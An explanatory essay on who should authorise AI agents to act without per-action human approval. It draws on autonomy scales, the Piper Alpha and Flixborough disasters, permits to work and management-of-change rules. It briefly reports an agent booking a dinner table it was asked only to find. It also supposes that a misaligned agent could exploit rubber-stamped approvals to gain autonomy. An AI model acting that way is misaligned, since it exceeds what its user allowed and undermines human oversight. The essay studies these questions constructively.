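# Who should decide when an AI agent moves from advising to acting

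## What promoting an agent means, and who could decide it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that can use tools to take actions such as searching a database, sending an email, running code or paying out money. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. In the cautious arrangement, the agent recommends an action and a member of staff carries it out. Someone may later decide to let the agent act by itself, but it is not settled who should make that decision.

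Customer refunds are a small-scale example of the change. *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (AWS News, 2025) describes agents that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added to its call-centre software in December 2025. They pulled up a caller's order history, calculated the refund and recommended actions to a human representative. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a later agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund itself. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgment.

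The 2025 agent was an advisor on refunds because its output took effect only when a person approved it or carried it out. The 2026 agent is an actor for refunds below the limit, which take effect without a person approving each one. A promotion is a decision that lets an agent take a class of actions without approval of each one, and a demotion withdraws that permission. The decider is the person, body or rule with the authority to promote. In this example, AWS is the vendor, the company that builds and sells the agent, and the deployer is a retailer that uses it to serve its own customers.

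AWS also sells a more restrictive arrangement for the same task. 최 (2026) explains in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원⋯"실행·이력 확인까지"*, a Korean news report, that an agent can start a refund by entering the order number and the customer's reason. The eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment then run in an order fixed by the company, and the agent cannot skip steps or change the order. The agent therefore acts when it starts a refund but remains an advisor on paying it.

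Permissions apply to an action class, a group of actions with similar consequences, rather than to the agent as a whole. Refunds under $100 might be one class and refunds above it another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing autonomy separately for each class of task, at the level where the expected harm balances the cost of human review. Problems arise when an agent treats permission for one class as permission for another. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, argues that permission to read an inbox should not become permission to send from it, and retells the story of an investor who asked a personal assistant agent only to find open dinner reservations. The agent also booked a table, which is a different class of action, and the investor ended up with a $200 cancellation fee.

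### Capability and permission

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability, so an agent is not promoted simply by becoming more capable. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. By this definition, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step.

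Their scale has five levels, each with its own role for the user. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's ability, they ask one agent five times, once at each level, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model, tools and computer stay the same throughout.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
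|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes code as the user works | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out the tasks the user hands over | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent |
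| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits a blocker or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and finishes alone | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

No two adjacent rows cleanly separate advising from acting. At level 2 the agent already carries out whatever the user delegated. At level 4 it acts for most of its work but only advises on actions that need sign-off, so a decision to move an agent to level 4 is incomplete until someone has listed those actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that marks the boundary more clearly. Its levels are observing, recommending, acting after human approval, and acting alone within set limits, with a further level for agents that delegate to others. On this scale, promotion is the step from acting after approval to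 acting alone.

Even that boundary can blur in use. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action before it runs, but a person who sees enough prompts may stop reading them. If they approve every request unread, the agent is an advisor in name only. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, and add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the inattention to gain more autonomy.

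*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), builds the distinction between capability and permission into a procedure for the company's own reviews. Reviewers first grade what a system can do on a five-step scale, and the grade sets a ceiling on its permitted autonomy. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a permitted level at or below that ceiling. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application needs a redesign. At the second of the five permitted levels, the agent only advises. At the third, it begins to act under supervision, and its failures become unwanted actions instead of bad advice. The paper's principle for the whole scale is that an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to accept accountability for.

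Two systems in use at the company operate one level below what they could technically do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole repair unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt the systems that depend on the data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The company limits it to advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

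The accountability principle is only as strict as the consequences for whoever is accountable. A company that expects to pay for a mistake will probably keep permissions low, while one that expects customers or neighbours to bear the damage can accept "accountability" at little risk to itself. Zheng and colleagues also leave the question of how consistently reviewers assign the levels to later work.

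Usage data also suggest that permission and capability change separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped. The longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly, without the jumps at each new model that capability alone would predict. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Zheng and colleagues describe a similar gap at their own company, ExxonMobil, but call it a deliberate governance choice. They differ partly because Anthropic sells agents and ExxonMobil has to live with what agents do. The disagreement also depends on what happens when an agent fails, which capability scores don't measure.

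### Five powers that different parties can hold

Authority over a promotion can be split into the powers to propose it, supply evidence, decide, veto, and demote the agent later. A call-centre manager who wants shorter queues might propose promoting the refund agent. AWS might supply test results, and the retailer might supply the agent's track record, which counts its successes and failures on that class of refund. The finance director might decide, and the fraud team might have a veto. Whoever is on shift when the agent starts paying the wrong people needs the power to demote it.

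Dividing these roles matters because a party that both proposes a promotion and supplies the evidence can choose what the decider sees. Demotion depends more on speed than on deliberation, so a body that meets monthly may be suited to deciding promotions but too slow to handle demotions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) builds this difference into its design. To be promoted, an agent needs evidence of competence on the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation, but the system demotes it automatically when quality falls.

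Feng and colleagues propose splitting the decision differently, through "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the level of autonomy the developer proposes and no higher. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would check the evidence, run its own private tests, and then issue a certificate for that level or refuse. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

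A certificate of this kind sets the maximum autonomy an agent may have, but it doesn't settle whether a particular retailer should let the agent pay refunds of a particular size. Feng and colleagues also set out to keep autonomy separate from capability, yet the test they sketch comes close to measuring capability. Evaluators add human help step by step until the agent passes a success threshold, then grade its autonomy by the least help it needed.

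In commercial products, the powers are often divided informally. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but the user who creates an agent can change that setting. Agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. The vendor's default and one user's setting together amount to a promotion, though quite possibly neither party thinks of it as one.

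### Five candidates

The employee who works with the agent every day sees its mistakes first and can stop it mid-task. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be watching it, though harder tasks could also explain the interruptions.

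A safety committee can include people who know the law, the risks and the neighbouring systems, and whose deadlines don't depend on the decision. Hazardous industries have long required something similar, with permits to work for single dangerous jobs and management-of-change reviews for lasting changes to a plant.

The argument for a regulator is that it can act for patients, road users or customers who bear the risk but are outside the contract and have no say in the company's decision. It can also demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private.

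Vendors know the model and can learn from failures across many customers. When a vendor finds a fault, it can tighten the default for all of them at once, so each deployer does not have to discover the fault on its own.

Finally, a rule could promote an agent automatically after a set number of successes. It would apply the same standard to every agent, regardless of deadlines or sales pressure. However, deciding how many successes are enough is a statistical question, and some of the answers are unwelcome.

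### What to ask of each decider

Organizations that run oil platforms, chemical plants, driverless-car fleets and AI laboratories have all had to give somebody this kind of authority. Their choices can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

Vendors and deployers each lack some of the information relevant to the decision. Staufer and colleagues point out that the vendor of an agent-building platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, while the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of their 30 agents. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one session, so it may see a payment without seeing what led to it.

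Whoever decides to promote an agent can gain from doing so. A deployer saves wages, an engineer saves time, and a vendor sells more of its product. Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring human approval of every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The usage data partly support this argument, but Anthropic sells agents, so one would expect it to give this advice.

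A decider who is harmed by only one kind of error will tend to correct only that kind. A retailer loses money when the refund agent pays too much, but it may never hear about a wrongly refused refund, because the customer bears that loss.

How quickly the decider could demote an agent depends partly on how soon someone notices a problem. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light and security controls detected only 11. Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, and some business platforms offer only a switch that halts every agent at once. A decider who has only that switch may hesitate to use it over problems with one class of refunds.

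It can be hard to hold the decider to account. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran executives through a simulated agent failure at a mock company. The audit trails had too little detail to reconstruct what the agent had done, the vendor contracts did not specify who was responsible for its errors, and responsibility for oversight was "assumed rather than assigned". California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but a vendor and a deployer can still blame each other. If an automatic rule makes the decision, the one to hold to account is whoever chose its threshold.

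## Permits to work and the Piper Alpha fire

Supervisors on oil platforms and in chemical plants often decide whether a crew may take equipment apart while the plant around it keeps running. They record the decision in a permit to work, a signed, time-limited document that authorises one hazardous job under stated precautions. The crew can then work without asking permission for each step, but that authority ends when the permit expires.

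### How a permit works

The standard British guide is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), which engineers know as HSG250. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, published it.

A job starts with a request that describes the task, the equipment and the place. Someone who knows the plant works out what could go wrong, including whether another job nearby could interfere, and writes down the precautions. Technicians then isolate the equipment by cutting its power and closing the valves that could let in fuel or pressure, preferably locking them so that nobody reopens them by mistake.

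The issuing authority, who is responsible for that part of the plant and is not doing the job, signs next to confirm that the isolations are in place and set the permit's expiry time. The crew leader signs to accept the permit and confirm that the crew understands the hazards. Copies go on display at the worksite and in the control room, where people not involved in the job can find out about it.

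If the work runs into the next shift, the outgoing and incoming staff check the equipment and sign the permit over with a new expiry time. The crew has no authority to continue without that extension. When the crew finishes the work, it signs to hand the equipment back, and the issuing authority cancels the permit once tests show the equipment is fit to run.

### The night of 6 July 1988

The American company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate into the pipeline that carried the oil ashore. Condensate is a liquid, in this case mostly propane. One pump ran while the other was on standby. Most of the wreckage sank, so Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had to reconstruct the accident largely from what witnesses remembered.

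On 6 July, staff shut down pump A for maintenance on its motor coupling. While it was off, fitters removed its pressure safety valve for testing, under a separate permit. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, the valve was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. The fitters almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate, called a blind flange, but nobody tested it for leaks.

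The valve passed its test that afternoon. According to an article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), the fitter had no lifting equipment to hoist it back into place and suspended the permit until the next day. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, adds that the supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operators the job's status. At the shift handover, staff discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had noted the valve in the control-room log or the maintenance log. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade, so an operator who went there to check on pump A would have had to know which trade to look under.

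Pump B stopped at about 21.45 and would not restart. The operators knew pump A was out of service, but also that work on its coupling had not begun, so it seemed reasonable to restart it. They only had to restore the power and reopen two valves, neither of which had a lock.

The permit system was still in use during these last minutes. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) reports evidence that a production supervisor collected the permit for pump A and signed it off, and that the maintenance supervisor then signed it too. The permit did not mention the missing valve.

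Nobody who saw the leak survived, so the restart is an inference. Cullen concluded that about 30 kilograms of condensate most likely escaped through the loose flange in thirty seconds and then ignited. The first explosion, at about 22.00, broke an oil line. From 22.20 the heat ruptured the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and the escaping gas fed a fire the crew could not have put out. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two members of a rescue boat's crew.

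### Steps that existed only on paper

Parts of Occidental's written permit procedure would have alerted the operators to the missing valve if staff had followed them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety and Macleod and Richardson describe what staff did instead.

| Written procedure | Usual practice on Piper Alpha |
|---|---|
| Maintenance and operations staff inspect the worksite together and sign off the permit | Maintenance staff signed alone, because the operators were busy with their own handover |
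| The supervisor returns the permit in person to the responsible operator | Supervisors often left it on the control-room desk |
| Every permit carries the required signatures and gas-test results | Staff often left these blank |

Each shortcut saved a few minutes at the busiest time of the day. At a National Academies workshop, a survivor named Rae recalled that when he went to the control room to get an electrical isolation permit signed, he sometimes found nobody there and would get a coffee and wait.

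The inquiry found that the permit procedure itself was inadequate, as well as badly taught, followed and monitored, so better discipline might not have been enough. The permits for the pump and the valve did not refer to each other, and a supervisor could read one carefully without learning anything about the other.

Managers had reasons to suspect problems with the permit system. A rigger had died on the platform in September 1987, in an accident that exposed faults in permits and handovers. Occidental pleaded guilty over the death but made no substantial improvements. A senior maintenance technician also raised concerns at the company's headquarters about permits. But the safety operator who monitored the system reported no problems, so managers assumed there were none.

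The people who signed also had an interest in the outcome. A production supervisor has to keep oil flowing, and with pump B down, that meant using pump A. Rae said that Occidental would normally have shut down the platform for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves, but that in 1988 demand and cash flow were too high for the company to consider it. By Rae's account, the conflict between safety and production began well before 21.45.

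The platform's fire pumps show why it is risky to assume that human control is always safer. The pumps could start automatically, but staff switched them to manual when divers were in the water, because the intakes could suck a diver in. Other rigs did this only while divers were close to the intakes. On Piper Alpha, diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that this practice was peculiar to that platform, and an audit in 1983 had recommended ending it. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching the switches. Working pumps might not have saved the platform, since tests that May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst. Even so, Occidental had disabled the pumps' automatic start for a good but temporary reason and had set no time for restoring it.

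### The safety case and a new regulator

At the time of the fire, the Department of Energy oversaw the development of Britain's oil and gas and inspected offshore platforms for safety. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, some of which led to prosecutions. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Cullen thought these inspections paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990).

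Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one required every operator to write a safety case, a document showing that the operator has identified the major hazards and controls them, that its safety management system is adequate, and that people on board have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. A new installation could not start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators also had to audit their own practice, and the regulator would check those audits.

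The new rules mostly set goals and left the methods to operators. In a later debate (Hansard, 1991), Wakeham argued that detailed rules could not cover the variety of work offshore and would get in the way of better techniques. He also cited Cullen's view that a regulator cannot take direct responsibility for managing safety day by day. The operator therefore proposes and supplies the evidence, the regulator can refuse the installation as a whole, and staff on the platform still sign each permit. Feng and colleagues propose a similarly structured "autonomy case" for AI agents, in which an outside body judges the developer's evidence.

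Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE in April 1991. The usual explanation, repeated in the Loss Prevention Bulletin article, is that Cullen saw a conflict of interest in a department that also developed oil and gas. But Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had not based the recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but his opponents could check his account against the report, which he had published that day.

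His main opponent in the debate, Frank Dobson, put much of the blame on staffing. By Dobson's figures, the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and nine of its 46 safety posts were vacant. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. If Dobson was right about 1988, an independent regulator with eight inspectors could have missed the same faults. The argument for separating safety from the promotion of oil production is still good, because even an official acting in good faith has a reason to avoid delays if they have to deliver more oil, but Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for it than the usual explanation implies.

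HSE can prosecute a company when permits are missing, but it does not sign them. Chemical Processing's *Tata Chemicals Guilty in 2016 Worker Death* reports that a court fined Tata Chemicals £1.125 million over a worker's 2016 death, after HSE found no permit in place for hazardous work in a live plant.

### A permit for an agent

A permit for an AI agent would cover one task on named systems until a stated time. Someone other than the requester would sign it, and the agent would lose its access when the permit expired. Suppose a faulty import has recorded 41,200 of a retailer's refunds in dollars instead of euros. An engineer wants an agent to correct them in the live database while the website and the payment service are using it. The permit might read as follows.

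| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Change the currency from dollars to euros on the 41,200 refund records from the faulty import |
| Systems | The refunds table only; no access to customer accounts or the payment service |
| Requester | The engineer who maintains the refund software |
| Hazards | The agent changes the wrong records; the payment service mistakes corrected records for new refunds and pays them twice |
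| Isolation | The database administrator pauses refund payments, locks the restart button and tests a backup |
| Issuing authority | The database administrator on duty |
| Limits | Batches of 500 records; the database halts the agent if a batch changes an unexpected number |
| Expiry | 20.00 to 22.00 tonight, after which the agent's login stops working |
| Display | The operations log and the payment service's restart screen both show the permit |
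| Shift handover | The incoming administrator checks the work and signs, or the agent stops |
| Hand-back and cancellation | The administrator checks the results, deletes the login, restarts payments and cancels the permit |

Customers might start complaining at 21.15 that their refunds have not arrived, and a colleague who knows nothing about the currency job might try to restart the payment service. Like the operators who turned to pump A, the colleague has a service down and an apparently simple way to restore it. But here the restart button is locked, and the screen beside it shows which permit is open and whom to call.

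If the agent has finished 60 batches when its access expires at 22.00, it has corrected 30,000 records and left 11,200 wrong. Ending its access prevents further changes but does not make the database safe to use, just as suspending the valve permit for the night left a pipe without its safety valve. The payment service should therefore stay locked until the administrator cancels the permit, even if that happens the next morning.

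Software has an advantage over paper at hand-back because a login can expire without anyone remembering to remove it. Decades after Piper Alpha, the Loss Prevention Bulletin article lists missing hand-back signatures as a common fault in permit systems. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns that moving from paper to electronic permits brings its own risks, and advises companies to train staff in the permit process as well as the software.

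The administrator and the engineer who uses the agent are both employees who know the systems, but the administrator gains little from finishing the currency job tonight and is answerable for the database if it fails. An administrator who is blamed for a damaged database but not for late refunds may refuse too often, which is the opposite of the production supervisor's bias.

### Thousands of actions under one signature

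The obvious objection to the comparison is that a fitter might spend an afternoon on one valve, while an agent may take thousands of actions in an hour. At ten seconds each, approving the 41,200 corrections one by one would take the administrator 114 hours. Nobody would read the requests for long, a problem already familiar from coding agents.

However, a permit to work authorises a whole job, as the valve permit on Piper Alpha did, rather than each movement the fitter makes. An agent's permit can likewise cover a bounded task, with one signature for all 83 batches. The administrator has to understand the boundary of the task and the damage possible inside it, and a description of both fits on a page even when the list of actions does not.

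This reply works only for tasks with a clear boundary, such as "Correct the currency on these records." If the task is "Make the database faster," nobody can list in advance which settings or tables the agent will need to change. For such a job, the agent could remain an advisor until it has produced a specific plan, and the administrator could issue a permit for that plan.

A written limit is also less reliable for an agent than for a fitter. A fitter with a permit to test a valve knows from experience that it does not cover the pump next door, but Vogel's example of the unrequested dinner booking shows that an agent may not make the same inference. The agent's login should therefore block any change its permit does not cover, so that the limit does not depend on how the agent interprets the text. An agent could also finish all 83 batches before the administrator had opened the log, so the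 check on each batch has to be automatic.

Permits can also become too numerous to issue carefully. If a company ran 200 agents with five tasks each per day, and each permit took five minutes to check, the checking would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. HSE advises overloaded permit offices to spread the work out or provide more authorisers at busy times. A company with many agents would probably have to reserve permits for the kinds of action in which a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse.

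A computer program could check permits against each other much better than the safety office on Piper Alpha did. Before issuing a permit, the program could compare it with every other open permit, including suspended ones, and flag any that involve the same system. This would work only if each permit listed all the systems that the task affects. On Piper Alpha, the valve's permit would have had to name pump A, which was one floor below.

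A permit is also a poor fit for ongoing work. If the retailer wanted the agent to correct currencies every night, the administrator could sign a new permit each evening, but would soon be signing out of habit. The nightly corrections would be a lasting change to how the retailer's systems run, which in a hazardous industry would call for a management-of-change review.

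## Management of change after the Flixborough explosion

Before anyone makes a lasting change to a plant, a management-of-change review requires someone to write down the reason for it, its possible effects on safety and who may approve it. The explosion at Flixborough, in eastern England, on 1 June 1974 is a classic case of an accident involving a change that nobody had reviewed in this way. Mundy (2024) notes in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that few people in the industry appreciated the idea of management of change at the time.

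### A pipe drawn in chalk

Nypro's works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol, flowed under pressure through a chain of six reactors, each slightly lower than the one before. A government-appointed Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses. Its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), describes how the plant's staff came to replace one of the reactors with a pipe.

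On the evening of 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long, and managers and engineers met and agreed to remove the reactor, run a bypass pipe from the fourth to the sixth, and restart the plant. Only Blackman, an engineer, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five had the same fault. Everyone at the meeting saw the pipe as a routine plumbing job, and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

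The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could hold the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so they had to weld three lengths into a dog-leg, which they fitted between two bellows, flexible joints that let pipework expand. Pressure in a bent pipe pushes the joints sideways, and bellows are not built for that. Nobody calculated this force or consulted the British Standard or the manufacturer's design guide, which warned against using two bellows out of line without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Blackman sketched a support for the pipe, but nobody built it and he did not insist.

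The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, and the bypass gave no trouble for two months. On 1 June, as staff restarted the plant after repairing a different leak, the bypass tore away and the escaping vapour exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been on site if it had not been a Saturday.

Before the April restart, staff tested the bypass for leaks but not for strength. The leak test went up to 9 kilograms per square centimetre, slightly above the operating pressure of 8.8. A test to the British Standard would have gone above 11, the pressure at which the safety valves opened, and the court thought it would almost certainly have broken the pipe while the plant contained no cyclohexane. The Chemical Engineer (2024) describes calculations in which the bypass could withstand normal operation but its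 bellows would probably fail at about 10.5. Two months without trouble were therefore weak evidence that the bypass would survive a rise in pressure.

The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* notes that engineers have disputed the exact cause of the explosion ever since. The evidence that nobody properly reviewed the design came from staff who had been at the meeting, so it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

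### The vacant post

Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in 1974, and the company had not yet replaced him. The services engineer, whose qualifications were mainly electrical, coordinated the department in the meantime. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers. Nypro knew about the gap and had told its engineers they could call a Mr Hughes, a senior engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned part of Nypro. Nobody called him about the bypass. Hughes told the court that he would have kept the plant shut until staff had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack.

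Staff on Piper Alpha skipped steps in a written procedure, but at Flixborough nobody had to ask whether the job needed a mechanical engineer, and the people present did not know enough mechanical engineering to raise the question themselves. The court cleared them of knowingly taking a risk, but had no doubt that their wish to resume production led them to overlook the danger. Inspecting the other reactors would have taken several days, and the court believed, though it was not certain, that someone would have noticed at least some of the pipe's problems in that time.

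The crack came from an earlier change that had looked even more trivial. Staff had sprayed cooling water on small leaks to dilute the cyclohexane, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel.

### What the American rule leaves open

In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, a rule to prevent chemical accidents or limit the harm they do to workers. The current text is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations (29 CFR 1910.119). Its paragraph (l) requires employers to have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures.

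The paragraph exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This covers a new valve with the same specification as the old one, but not a bent pipe in place of a reactor. Before making any other change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and the authorisation it requires. The employer must also update its safety information and procedures and, before the plant restarts, train the people whose work the change affects.

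If the modification is large enough to alter the safety information, paragraph (i) also requires a pre-startup safety review. Before dangerous chemicals enter the equipment, the employer must confirm that the construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place, training is complete and the change has met the requirements of paragraph (l). At Flixborough, a reviewer would have had only a chalk drawing to check the construction against.

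Paragraph (l) of the rule requires the employer to settle who authorises a change but does not name anyone. For hazard analysis, the periodic study of what could go wrong in a process, the rule requires a team with engineering expertise and at least one employee who has experience of the process. It sets no such condition for authorising a change. Nypro's general works manager attended the meeting about the bypass and could have signed a change form in good faith. The court was stricter. It recommended that after any significant modification to a pressure system holding hazardous materials, a person recognised as competent by the appropriate authority should inspect and test the system before anyone used it again.

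A company can also weaken its reviews by losing key staff. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that a 2009 OSHA memorandum explained when personnel changes need their own management-of-change review. The departure of Nypro's only senior mechanical engineer would be a good candidate for such a review, as would the departure of the only employee who understands an AI agent's logs.

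### Eight tests at a nuclear plant

Under the OSHA rule, the employer can authorise a change of any size. American nuclear regulation divides that authority between the plant's operator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each operator keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents the operator has analysed. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), lets the operator change what the report describes without asking the NRC if the change does not alter the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the operator needs a licence amendment first.

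The left-hand column below puts the tests in plain words. The right-hand column adapts them to a retailer's refund agent.

| The operator needs prior approval if the change would | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Make an accident it has already analysed more than minimally more frequent | The agent pays wrong refunds more often |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | The check on refund size fails more often |
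| Make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse | Each wrong refund can be larger |
| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | If the check fails, the agent can pay out more before anyone notices |
| Make a new type of accident possible | The agent can now delete orders as well as pay refunds |
| Let safety equipment malfunction with a result nobody has analysed | The agent can edit the log that the fraud team relies on |
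| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Someone raises the cap on total refunds per day |
| Depart from the method the operator used to analyse safety | Someone replaces the test the agent had to pass |

The operator applies these tests itself. It must record why a change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. The NRC may therefore catch an operator that applies the tests carelessly, though possibly long after the change.

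In July 2026 the NRC proposed two amendments to this section as part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. One would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an accident or malfunction would become only minimally more likely. The other would let them change some methods of analysis without prior review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models. Comments were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same executive order, so the eight tests were presumably still in force then.

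The second amendment resembles a promotion for the operator. The condition about checking matters because operators could use their methods of analysis to answer the other tests, and a faulty new method could lead them to conclude wrongly that a dangerous change was minor. Companies that use AI agents have the same problem if the team that wants an agent promoted can also rewrite the test for promotion.

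### Which changes to an agent are replacements in kind

A replacement in kind has to match a specification, so a company needs to write one before it promotes an agent. The refund agent's specification would list the model version, the instructions, the tools, the spending limits, the actions that need approval, and the credentials (logins and keys) that determine which systems the agent can reach.

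Screening then means checking whether the changed agent still matches the specification the decider approved. If it does, the engineer who maintains the agent can make the change and log it. Otherwise, someone outside the engineer's team answers the eight questions in the table. If every answer is no, the manager of the refund team can approve the change with a written explanation. If any answer is yes, the decision goes to whoever has the authority to promote the agent.

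| Change | Replacement in kind? | A similar change that would be |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | No | The vendor moves the same version to different servers |
| New tool | No | A new search tool reads the same records under the same limits |
| Wider credential | No, even if nobody expects the agent to use the extra access | An engineer replaces an expiring password with one that gives the same access |
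| Removed approval prompt | No; this is a promotion and always goes to the decider | An engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt |

The most debatable question is whether a new model version counts as a replacement in kind. The bypass at Flixborough passed the checks its designers thought of, carrying the flow and holding the working pressure, but it failed under a sideways force that nobody had considered. A new model could likewise pass the company's refund tests and fail in a way nobody tested. An engineer could argue that passing those tests should still be enough, because engineers choose pumps by flow and pressure, and a model's specification could also describe performance instead of naming a version. But engineers know most of the properties that matter in a pump and much less about how a new model will respond to an unusual complaint. Models also differ measurably on the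 same work.

A model update should therefore require a new decision about whether the agent may act. Instead of starting over, the company can keep using the old version to handle refunds while the new one only makes recommendations on the same cases, and the decider can approve the switch after comparing them. If the vendor withdraws the old version before then, the agent goes back to advising. The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates in advance so that the company can review them.

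Under this rule, customers would go on suffering the old model's errors during the comparison, even if the new one would make fewer mistakes from its first day. For small refunds, a day of parallel running might be enough. If the update fixes a serious fault, the company could demote the old version at once and let staff approve refunds until the decider has looked at the new one.

### A change record for write access

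Suppose the retailer's faulty import keeps recording refunds in the wrong currency. Every night an agent reads the refund records and lists corrections, which staff make in the morning. The engineer wants the agent to make the corrections itself, which requires write access, the ability to change records. A completed change record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent may correct the currency on refund records each night without approval |
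| Proposer | The engineer who maintains the refund software |
| Replacement in kind? | No. The approved specification gives the agent read access only |
| Technical basis | In 60 nights the agent proposed 6,000 corrections. Staff rejected 12, all on orders paid in two currencies, which the agent will now leave to staff |
| Effect on safety | The agent could put a correct record into the wrong currency, and customers would receive the wrong amount. A cap of 200 records a night, each under $100, keeps the refunds at risk below $20,000 |
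| Result of screening | Yes to a new type of accident: until now the agent could not alter a record |
| Changes to procedures | Finance staff check 20 corrections each morning before payments start |
| Time period | 90 days, after which the write access ends unless the finance director renews it |
| Authorisation | The database administrator approves the login; the finance director approves the promotion |
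| Stand-in | If either post is vacant, the change waits for a named expert from outside the team |
| Training | Finance and night-shift staff practise withdrawing the access and restoring the previous day's records |
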